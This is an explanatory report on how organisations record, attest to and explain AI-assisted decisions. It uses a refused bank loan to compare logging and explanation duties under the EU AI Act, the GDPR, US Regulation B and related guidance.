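# Attestation and Evidence of How AI Decisions Are Made

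## What a record of an AI decision has to show

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a payout. When the person concerned objects, or a regulator asks, the organisation has to show how it reached the decision, and what it can show depends largely on what it kept at the time. A *decision record* is the stored data about one decision (inputs, software versions, settings, outputs, human actions and times). Other evidence includes documents describing the whole AI system, explanations produced afterwards, and *attestations*, which are statements that something is true, made by a person, firm or device that others can hold to the statement or check.

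Laws increasingly require organisations to keep some of this evidence, but they are less clear about which records would settle which dispute. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems, meaning those in listed sensitive uses or regulated products, to allow automatic logging of events. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article does not name the records that would settle a particular claim.

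### The refused loan

Suppose a self-employed designer asks a bank for a loan of 12,000 euros. The bank runs the application through a scoring model, which the bank trained on its past loans to estimate the risk of default from about two hundred items of data. The application scores 571, and bank policy sends anything below 600 to a human underwriter. A language model, a program that reads and writes text, has also turned six months of bank statements into a half-page summary that mentions irregular income and two returned payments. The bank pays to use this model, which runs on another company's servers. The underwriter looks at the score and the summary and refuses the loan. Two months later the applicant complains that one of the returned payments was the bank's mistake, and asks why the score was so low.

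The company behind the language model is its *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The bank fills both roles for the scoring model, so its staff can open the model file and look up the training data and test results. For the language model, the bank has only what the provider hands over. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns in *Documentation* that organisations that buy a system may have to get some of the information they need from the vendor.

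### What the complaint may turn on

Whoever handles the complaint may have to answer five questions, and no single piece of evidence answers all of them.

| Question | In the loan case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which data went in, what came out, and what the underwriter did | A log that the systems wrote as events occurred |
| Which system did it? | Which version of each model ran, with which settings and instructions | Version identifiers in the log, matched to release records |
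| Why did it give that output? | Why 571 and not 640 | Tests on the model itself |
| Who authorised it? | Whether someone with the authority to refuse this loan did so | An approval tied to this application and to a verified person |
| Can anyone trust the record? | Whether someone changed an entry or left one out | A second record that the bank's lending team does not control |

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, which are programs that use a language model to research and place trades. They write that a firm running one must be able to say what the agent knew, why it acted, what it did and how far anyone can trust that account. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

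Even a record of what happened can easily leave out too much. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts ordinary compliance logging, which typically notes that a decision occurred and which system made it, with a fuller trace that also keeps the available data, the model version, the computed features and the thresholds. For the loan, the ordinary log would be one line with a date, a system name and the word "refused", which would be true but almost useless for the complaint.

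Identifying the system is harder when the model runs on someone else's servers. Ren and colleagues point out that vendors update hosted models, so the configuration a firm tested may not be the one running. A log entry that gives only the language model's product name doesn't show which configuration ran. The bank's own settings file shows only what the system could do, so a record of the run is also needed to show what it did.

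Zhao gives a constructed example about authorisation. A firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, the separate system that issues permissions, holds no permission for that message. The click shows that the interface logged an event under somebody's account, but not that anyone with authority approved this document for this recipient, as the firm's policy required. Even a perfect permission on file would not show what the approver understood. The underwriter's click on "refuse" has the same limits. It records an account name and a time, but not whether the underwriter read the summary or only glanced at the score.

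A record alone cannot show whether it is true. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that any check that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Checking whether a record is true requires outside evidence, such as the original documents or a second record from a party the decision-maker does not control. Zhao proves a matching result about omissions. If a system scored an applicant twice and logged only the worse score, its log would look exactly like the log of a system that scored once. A digital signature on the log would not reveal the omission, because nobody altered an entry.

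A single exception disproves a claim about every decision. The claim "an underwriter decides every refusal" is false if one authenticated refusal has no matching entry in a complete record of human decisions. To support the claim, the bank needs independent evidence that would have exposed any exception.

### Descriptions, logs, explanations and attestations

Organisations often answer one of these questions with evidence for another. The most common substitute is probably a description of the system. The documents that set out an AI system's purpose, design, data, tests, limits and approvals make up its *system file*, and much official advice is about them. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, reports wide support for developers keeping records of design choices, training data and test results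 for each version. One respondent wanted deployers to record what they deployed and what had changed since development. These records are useful, but they don't show how the system reached a particular decision. For example, the scoring model's test report doesn't tell the applicant why the bank refused the loan, because the report would be the same if the bank had granted it.

The strength of an event log is that it covers this particular applicant's case. It records the score, the cut-off, the text of the summary and the minute the underwriter acted, but it includes reasons only if somebody typed them in.

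An explanation of an output does offer reasons, and it is the easiest of the four to overrate. It is usually a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has run. A language model will also give fluent reasons on request. Ren and colleagues treat an agent's stated reasoning as a claim to test and rank it as the weakest evidence they consider, below internal logs, re-runs, inspection of the model and confirmation from outside parties. In their invented example, an agent's own books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. The broker's statement is stronger evidence because the agent played no part in writing it. The ICO separates the categories in its own terms, asking organisations to document the process behind a system and, separately, the explanation of its outcome in the case at hand.

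In an attestation, a person or device vouches for a statement without adding detail to the record. The attestation's value therefore depends on which statement it covers.

### Who vouches for what

The word "attestation" has three meanings in this field, and a supplier who advertises "attested" AI decisions could intend any of them.

In its plainest sense, attestation means that a responsible person signs a statement. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* is a one-page example. An officer of the insurer certifies, to the best of the officer's "knowledge and belief", that the company has reviewed the department's bulletin on AI and that any use it makes of AI is substantially consistent with the guidance. The officer also ticks a box to indicate whether the company has a written AI programme, is currently establishing one, or can show compliance by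 other means. Under the bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), insurers based in the state must submit the form every year, and the department expects their programmes to cover systems bought from third parties as well. A named person therefore answers for the company's programme, which may be unfinished, but does not certify that the company handled any given claim properly.

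A signature can also apply to a single decision. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares such signatures to a surgeon's on a consent form and a judge's on a ruling. It argues that signing makes surgeons and judges trusted without slowing them down, but offers no measurements to support this. It also argues, more convincingly, that a record makes someone answerable, but accountability also requires that their answer can lead to a correction or a sanction.

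In accountancy, attestation is work by an outside professional. The international standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In an *attestation engagement*, someone other than the practitioner measures or evaluates a subject against stated criteria, and the practitioner gathers evidence and reports whether the result is free from material misstatement. If the practitioner does the measuring, the standard calls it a direct engagement. The American definition, in *AT Section 101* from the PCAOB, the regulator of company auditors, also covers work on a subject or an assertion for which another party is responsible.

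Suppose the bank's management asserts that an underwriter reviewed every refusal in the first quarter, as policy required, and hires an accounting firm to report on that assertion. Management remains responsible for the assertion, and the firm is responsible for its conclusion about it. The firm can offer two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, it reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion. For *limited assurance*, it accepts more risk and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests a material misstatement. The firm tests a sample, which might not include the designer's loan.

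Engineers use "attestation" in a different sense. In *remote attestation*, hardware produces a signed report for a distant party, identifying the software running on it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles. An "attester", such as a server, produces evidence about its own state. A "verifier" compares the evidence with reference values and a policy. A "relying party" uses the verifier's result to decide whether to deal with the server. The evidence can build up in layers, with each layer measuring the next before it runs. For example, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, which then measures the core of the operating system. The first layer always depends on something the machine cannot establish for itself, so an "endorser", typically the manufacturer, vouches for it.

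If the language model's provider offered this, the bank could get good evidence about the software on the server that read the statements, provided the measurements covered the model as well as the programs around it. That evidence would not show whether "two returned payments" was a fair summary. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice one makes about that system.

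### Reconstructing a decision and explaining it

Reconstructing a decision means showing from records what went in, what ran, what came out and who acted. A bank can do this completely and still be unable to explain the output at all, which would mean identifying what led the model to produce it.

The bank can list all two hundred inputs to the score, name the exact version of the model, and get 571 again from the same data. If the model adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees, every step of the sum is in the file, and an auditor with enough time could check it by hand. But nobody has an account of the sum that is both accurate and short enough to understand. The problem is worse for a large language model. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that the reasons for such a model's decision exist, "if anywhere", in activation patterns (the numbers that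 pass through the network as it computes), which people cannot yet interpret.

Even good logs in plain text do not reliably show what caused a failure. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark called Who&When, built from failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5 percent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 percent.

The bank may also be tempted to offer a justification in place of an explanation. Brandes takes the distinction from earlier work: an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. The bank might write that it refuses applicants whose repayments would exceed 40 percent of income and that the designer's would have come to 46 percent. That may be an excellent reason to refuse and still have played no part in the score or in the underwriter's choice.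 Someone who drafts the answer after the complaint arrives can pick whichever reason looks best, and a later reader cannot tell an accurate late record from a rationalisation. Reasons therefore count as evidence of the decision only if somebody wrote them down when making it.

Organisations often don't explain why a case falls under the rule they cite, as when a lender's letter cites only "our lending criteria". Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that 25 online platforms had filed under EU law after restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading the figure was 24. The exact counts deserve little weight because the sample is small and a language model did the grading, which only the author checked.

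### Complexity and withheld access

A model is *opaque* when people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they can follow. This can happen because the model is too complex or because somebody withholds access to it. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which helped set the terms of this discussion, also lists technical illiteracy, but that is a limitation of the person examining the model, who can bring in an expert. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly describes opacity as a relation between a person and a system. For example, a bank's analysts may know which inputs its scoring model uses even if the model's designer does not.

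Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* reports that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. This restriction is a choice, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that ordinary legal reform can remove it through mandatory disclosure, audit access or exceptions to trade secrecy. A deployer can also negotiate access before signing a contract.

None of those measures addresses the complexity of the model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) holds that even full access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may not reveal why it produced a given output, and calls this opacity intrinsic to such systems. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) nevertheless advises against taking organisations' claims of technical opacity at face value, since opacity also shields the decision-maker from blame. It argues that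 the decision-maker chose the model, and so chose how opaque it would be. It adds that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, and that an organisation can usually disclose something useful about a complex model, such as its objective or its training data.

Both can be right, because complexity may well be intrinsic to a large neural network without the bank having had to use one. The argument from choice is strong for the scoring model. Lenders can score applicants with a short formula, so a bank that prefers several hundred decision trees ought to be able to show what it gained by them. The language model is a harder case, because fixed rules could have picked the returned payments out of the statements but would probably cope less well with a freelancer's untidy income. Because the bank chose the hosted model, it faces both obstacles. If the provider gave it the weights,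 the bank could check which model it had been using and test it freely, but it would still have billions of unlabelled numbers to interpret.

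## What the law requires organisations to record and explain

In the case of the refused loan, some laws require the bank and its suppliers to keep records, and others require the bank to give the applicant reasons. Legislators wrote these laws at different times and for different purposes, and the requirements are poorly coordinated. For example, the EU AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, but an applicant can ask for an explanation under data protection law well after that.

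### Records under the EU AI Act

The Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and pricing life and health insurance. The bank's scoring model is clearly covered. The language model's status is less clear, because summarising bank statements seems clerical, and Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task.

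The European Commission's draft guidelines largely rule out that argument. Kowalski (2026) reports in *AI Act* that the draft treats several AI systems as one when their joint outputs influence a decision about an individual, and that it treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk. Under that approach, the score and the summary belong to a single high-risk system, and involving an underwriter does not take it outside the Act. The Commission expected to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026.

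Article 11 requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes into use and keep it up to date. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The bank is the scoring model's provider, so it must produce and keep this documentation itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form.

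The European Commission's *Article 12* requires automatic logging for narrow purposes. A system must be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after launch, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. These purposes do not include answering one person's complaint. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scoring and leaves the detail to technical standards that are still in draft.

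Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require providers and deployers each to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can limit how long they keep logs, because it forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Banks must keep these logs and the technical documentation as part of the files that financial services law already requires of them. They may therefore have to keep the logs for much longer than six months, for a period that the AI Act doesn't specify.

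An authority can demand documentation and logs from a provider by making a reasoned request. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also get this material. Under the amended Article 77, they ask the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act), which obtains it from the provider or deployer if necessary. None of these articles gives the designer access to the logs.

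The phrase "under their control" matters a great deal for the hosted language model, because some of the logs are on the supplier's servers. The Act covers providers wherever they are established, including outside Europe, as Article 2 confirms in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the supplier sells a general-purpose tool, and the bank chose to use it for credit decisions. Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the provider of the resulting system. The supplier is therefore probably not the provider of any high-risk system, in which case the six-month rule does not apply to the logs on its servers.

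The amended Article 25 gives the bank some help in getting information from its suppliers. If somebody else turns a supplier's AI system into a high-risk one, the supplier must provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, and suppliers of general-purpose models have good reason to say so in their terms. Paragraph 4 has no such exception. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model or service used in it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The July amendments also introduced fines for breaching either requirement. A bank that wants the supplier's logs should write them into that agreement, because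 no other part of the Act provides a reliable way to get them.

### When the record-keeping duties start

These duties were to apply in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

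The transitional rule in Article 111(2) may matter more than the delay. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the duties start, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit was placed on the market or put into service, so a supplier can keep selling copies of an old model without new certification as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private companies have no final deadline.

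If the bank puts its scoring model into service in 2026 and doesn't change its design, it could still use the model to refuse loans in 2030 without the Act ever requiring a technical file or logs. Few credit models go unchanged that long, because lenders retrain them as the economy changes. Banks and regulators will probably argue early on about whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

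### What bank supervisors expect

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act that sets out what a bank must record about its models. For fifteen years the main text was supervisory guidance from 2011, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. It recommended documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works and its limits.

Three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued its version as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its version as the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC withdrew its 2011 bulletin, the matching booklet in its examiners' handbook, a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The new guidance still covers model development, validation, monitoring, governance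 and products bought from vendors. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models.

This guidance has limited value as a source of evidence. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because it considers them "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask the public for information about them instead.

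In the running case, the bank's scoring model fits the guidance's definition of a model because it applies statistical methods to produce a number. The guidance does not cover the language model that wrote the summary, although that is the hardest part of the process to reconstruct. Examiners can still object to unsafe practices or breaches of law, but they have no agreed description of what a good file on a language model contains.

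In Canada, by contrast, Guideline E-23, which the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, with no exemption for generative ones. Institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and document them from design to retirement, including those they buy from outside. E-23 is also guidance, but the supervisor expects institutions to follow it, whereas the American agencies have told banks they will not be criticised for departing from theirs. A bank operating in both countries will probably keep one set of records that meets the Canadian guideline, because keeping two would cost more.

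### Reasons under European data protection law

The designer can't get an answer under any of the record-keeping rules. In the EU, the oldest way to get one is through the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The organisation normally has one month to respond.

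The word "solely" is difficult because the bank can say that its underwriter took part in the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, that lawyers used to count human involvement only if the person had the training and authority to depart from the machine's proposal. But if someone was in a position to review each case, Article 22 was widely thought not to apply, even if the reviewer tended to defer to the machine.

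In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice widened what counts as an automated decision in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bureau would not have owed one and the bank would not have had one to give.

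In SCHUFA the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The designer's bank sends low-scoring applications to underwriters, so whether Article 22 applies depends on how they decide them. If they refuse 97 of every 100 applications that score below 600, the score effectively determines the decision and Article 22 very probably applies. If they approve 40 of every 100, the bank has a fair argument that it doesn't. One applicant's file can't show how often underwriters refuse, so the bank needs figures for all its referrals, which is a reason to keep records of approvals as well as refusals.

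*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, addresses how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, emphasises that the Court recognised a genuine right to an explanation of the specific decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result, clearly enough for her to contest that result.

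The Court also held that sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the computation is not enough, because she could not understand either. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the designer's case, the bank could report what the score would have been with one returned payment instead of two.

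The Court held that a company cannot withhold an explanation simply by invoking trade secrecy, and that national law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer sees. This helps a customer whose bank has the information and would rather not share it, but it helps less with the language model, because the bank cannot give a court the workings of a model it has never held.

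A second regulation, proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. It was still before the European Parliament when Kowalski described it in August 2026.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if they aren't based "solely" on it. Member states had to apply the directive through national law from 20 November 2026. A consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, express a view, and request a review. The directive protects people who borrow for private purposes, so it applies if the designer wanted the 12,000 euros for a kitchen, but probably not if the money was for studio equipment.

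### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act includes its own right to an explanation, which Parliament added late in the negotiations. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), a person can require the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III and that significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

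Article 86 of the AI Act improves on the GDPR because it does not require a decision to be fully automated. Its recital refers to decisions based "predominantly" on the system's output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that the article should cover any use that could substantially influence the result. Otherwise, they argue, it would add almost nothing to Article 22 of the GDPR after SCHUFA. They also argue that a deployer cannot avoid the duty by claiming it used a high-risk system only for a minor task. Both arguments are persuasive, but Wendehorst is not neutral, because an earlier study of hers called for individual rights of this kind. She and Dorffner write that the study helped bring Article 86 about.

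It is less clear what the explanation must contain. BEUC would like it to show whether the deployer broke the law, for instance by using a system with biased data or without effective human oversight. That goes beyond the article's wording. "Main elements of the decision" would naturally cover the score, the cut-off and the returned payments, but probably not a validation report. The article also sets no deadline for the answer, so BEUC requests guidelines with a short time limit for refusals.

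Whether the right exists yet is also disputable. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, so on the wording of Article 113 it has applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises clients that everything not already in force or postponed applies from that date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* likewise treat the general timetable as unchanged.

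A bank that wanted to refuse an explanation could still argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because Article 6(2), the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. This argument is not very strong, because Article 86 refers directly to Annex III to identify the systems it covers, and legislators who listed the postponed sections so precisely could have listed Article 86 too.

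The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It covers systems in service before 2 December 2027, which include any system that refuses a loan today. For these systems, "this Regulation", and not just its chapter on high-risk systems, applies to operators only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act's definition of operators includes deployers. Taken literally, the rule leaves Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to before December 2027, and it exempts unchanged older systems after that as well.

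The amending regulation's recitals suggest that the transitional period has a narrower purpose, which is to allow further units to be sold without new certification. That has little to do with explaining a decision to the person it affects, but a recital cannot override an article. The most defensible conclusion is that Article 86 formally applies and the designer may invoke it, but that a bank with an unchanged system has a respectable ground for refusing until a court rules otherwise. Relying on that ground would make little sense where the GDPR or consumer credit law entitles the applicant to much the same explanation.

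### Reasons under American law

American lenders have for decades had to give reasons for refusing credit, under rules that predate language models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them within 60 days.

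The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. Regulation B expressly rules out saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal reason just because the applicant would find it puzzling. It also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

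The commentary also covers procedures like the bank's, in which a lender scores an application first and passes it to a person if the score is neither high enough to approve nor low enough to refuse. If that person refuses the application, the lender must give reasons from both stages. The designer's notice must therefore draw on what lowered the score and on what the underwriter weighed. "Score of 571" would not be an adequate reason for the first stage, nor would "irregular profile" for the second.

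The duty is strict about which factors a lender must name, but it does not require the lender to say how or why a factor worked against the applicant. "Length of residence" is sufficient, without any statement that the residence was too short. A lawful notice can therefore leave the applicant unable to tell how much would have had to change, which is the information the EU court suggested giving in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

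The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Under Circular 2022-03, a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm to excuse vague reasons, so it should not use a model for credit decisions if it cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form when the real reason is something else, such as a pattern in the applicant's purchases. Neither circular appears to be among the 67 guidance documents the Bureau withdrew in May 2025. Withdrawing the circulars would not remove the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the statute and Regulation B.

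Regulation B also contains the clearest retention rule in this area. The lender must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it and the notice for 25 months after telling the applicant the outcome, or for 12 months if the credit is for a small business. The information used plainly includes the score. It ought to include the half-page summary too, since the underwriter read it before refusing, even though another company's server produced the text.

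Some states have added their own rules. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, issued under its consumer privacy act, took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must give notice beforehand, allow people to opt out in many cases, and explain on request the system's logic and how they used its output. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review takes a system outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, actually analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

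The requirements under California's privacy act will affect banks less than employers, because the act exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers, including most data about personal loans. Separate state civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required organisations using such AI to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how far AI contributed, and what data the system used. The legislature delayed the start from February to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 it appears to have replaced the Act with a narrower law on automated decisions that starts on 1 January 2027. Companies that built compliance programmes around the 2024 Act should check them against the new law.

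### The designer's loan in the EU and in the US

If the bank refuses the designer's loan in January 2027, US law requires it to send a notice within 30 days, even if the designer doesn't ask for one. The notice either lists the reasons, such as "returned payments", "irregular income" and "time in business", or offers to supply them. A designer who knows that one returned payment was the bank's own mistake then knows what to dispute, even though the notice leaves out how many points it took off the score. If the loan was personal, the bank must keep the score, the summary and the notice until at least early 2029. No supervisory guidance describes the file it should hold on the language model.

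In the EU the designer usually has to ask for the fuller explanation. If the loan was for private purposes, national consumer credit law entitles the designer to an explanation and a review. If it was for the business, the designer's rights depend on how heavily the underwriters rely on the score. If they follow it almost every time, the GDPR requires the bank to explain how it used the designer's data. If they exercise real judgement, the designer's present claim is weaker because it rests only on Article 86, whose start date is in doubt.

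The AI Act will not require the technical file and logs until December 2027, and perhaps not then if the bank leaves the system unchanged. It would be unwise to wait, because the bank has to answer GDPR requests from whatever records it kept, and a court that asks how a score was produced will not accept "logging was still optional" as an answer.

| Duty | Holder | Content | Retention period | Date |
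|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 18: technical documentation | Provider | Design, purpose and testing of the system | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6): logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least 6 months; banks follow financial services law | Same dates |
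| EU AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Deployer | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | None set | 2 August 2026 on the wording; effect on existing systems uncertain |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22: explanation | Organisation that controls the data | Logic actually applied to the person's data | No fixed period; no longer than necessary | In force since May 2018 |
| EU consumer credit directive: explanation and review | Lender | Logic and risks of the automated assessment | Depends on national law | 20 November 2026 |
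| US Regulation B: reasons for refusal | Lender | Specific principal reasons | 25 months; 12 for small-business credit | In force |
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2), non-binding | Banks, mainly above $30 billion in assets | Model development, validation and controls; no generative or agentic AI | None set | 17 April 2026 |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated financial institutions | Model inventory and life-cycle documents, AI included | Set by the institution | 1 May 2027 |
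| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses under the state privacy act; most personal-loan data exempt | Notice, logic and use of the output | 24 months for requests and responses | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| California civil rights rules | Employers | Data from automated decision systems | 4 years | 1 October 2025 |

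## Documenting the system: design, data, tests and approvals

The AI Act's list of technical documentation is a useful guide to what belongs in a system file, even for a bank that doesn't have to write one until December 2027. The list, in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, has nine headings, from the system's purpose to the plan for monitoring it after launch. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to writing the documentation, with examples.

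### What goes into the file

The table applies the main items to the bank's scoring model, with invented details.

| Item | What the bank might write | What an investigator could establish later |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimates the risk that an applicant for a personal or small-business loan will default | Whether the bank used the model on loans outside its purpose |
| Design choices | Predicts three missed payments within two years; uses several hundred decision trees because they beat a short formula in tests | What the bank wanted the model to predict, and what it gave up for accuracy |
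| Data | Loans granted from 2018 to 2024, with the rules for removing faulty entries | Whether the data included people like the applicant |
| Validation | Error rates overall and for particular groups, with signed test reports | What the bank had measured, when, and who answered for the result |
| Human oversight | Underwriters review every score below 600 and may approve the loan anyway | What the bank expected the underwriter to check, and with what information |
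| Known limits | Less accurate for irregular incomes | Whether the bank knew of the weakness before it refused the loan |
| Changes | New training run in March on more recent loans | Which description fits the model that ran on the day |

The annex requires the provider to document the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people the system is meant to be used on. The bank trained its scoring model on its own past loans, so the data include nobody it refused. The bank may have assumed that refused applicants would have repaid about as often as accepted ones with similar finances. An investigator who finds that assumption in the file can ask whether anyone checked it. If the assumption isn't recorded, there is some reason to think that nobody considered the problem.

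The provider also has to explain why its performance metrics suit the system, because a metric can be misleading. For example, if 95 of every 100 borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 95 percent of the time but useless for lending. The annex requires test reports to be dated and signed by the people responsible, so an investigator can check whether the bank ran a test before release or only after a complaint.

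The bank's language model is harder to document. Annex IV requires the provider to document how it used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems from third parties. The bank can describe the instructions it gave the model and where the summary appears on the underwriter's screen, but it can probably say little about the model's design or training data.

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file to be kept up to date. If the bank retrained the scoring model between the refusal and the complaint, the current file therefore describes a model that never scored the designer. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes over the system's life, but reconstructing an old file from a list of changes is slow and easy to get wrong, so the bank should keep every dated version.

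### Datasheets, cards and bills of materials

Several standard documents cover parts of what Annex IV requires, and most are older than the Act. A *datasheet* describes a dataset. A *data card* is similar and, according to the short history in *MetaGAI* (2026), covers where the data came from, how it was collected, whom it represents and what ethical questions it raises. Neither describes how a model trained on the data behaves.

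A *model card* is a summary of one model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in 2019, and *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to food labels and to the datasheets that come with electronic parts. A model card for the bank's scoring model would leave out most of the surrounding system, such as the cut-off of 600 and the underwriter.

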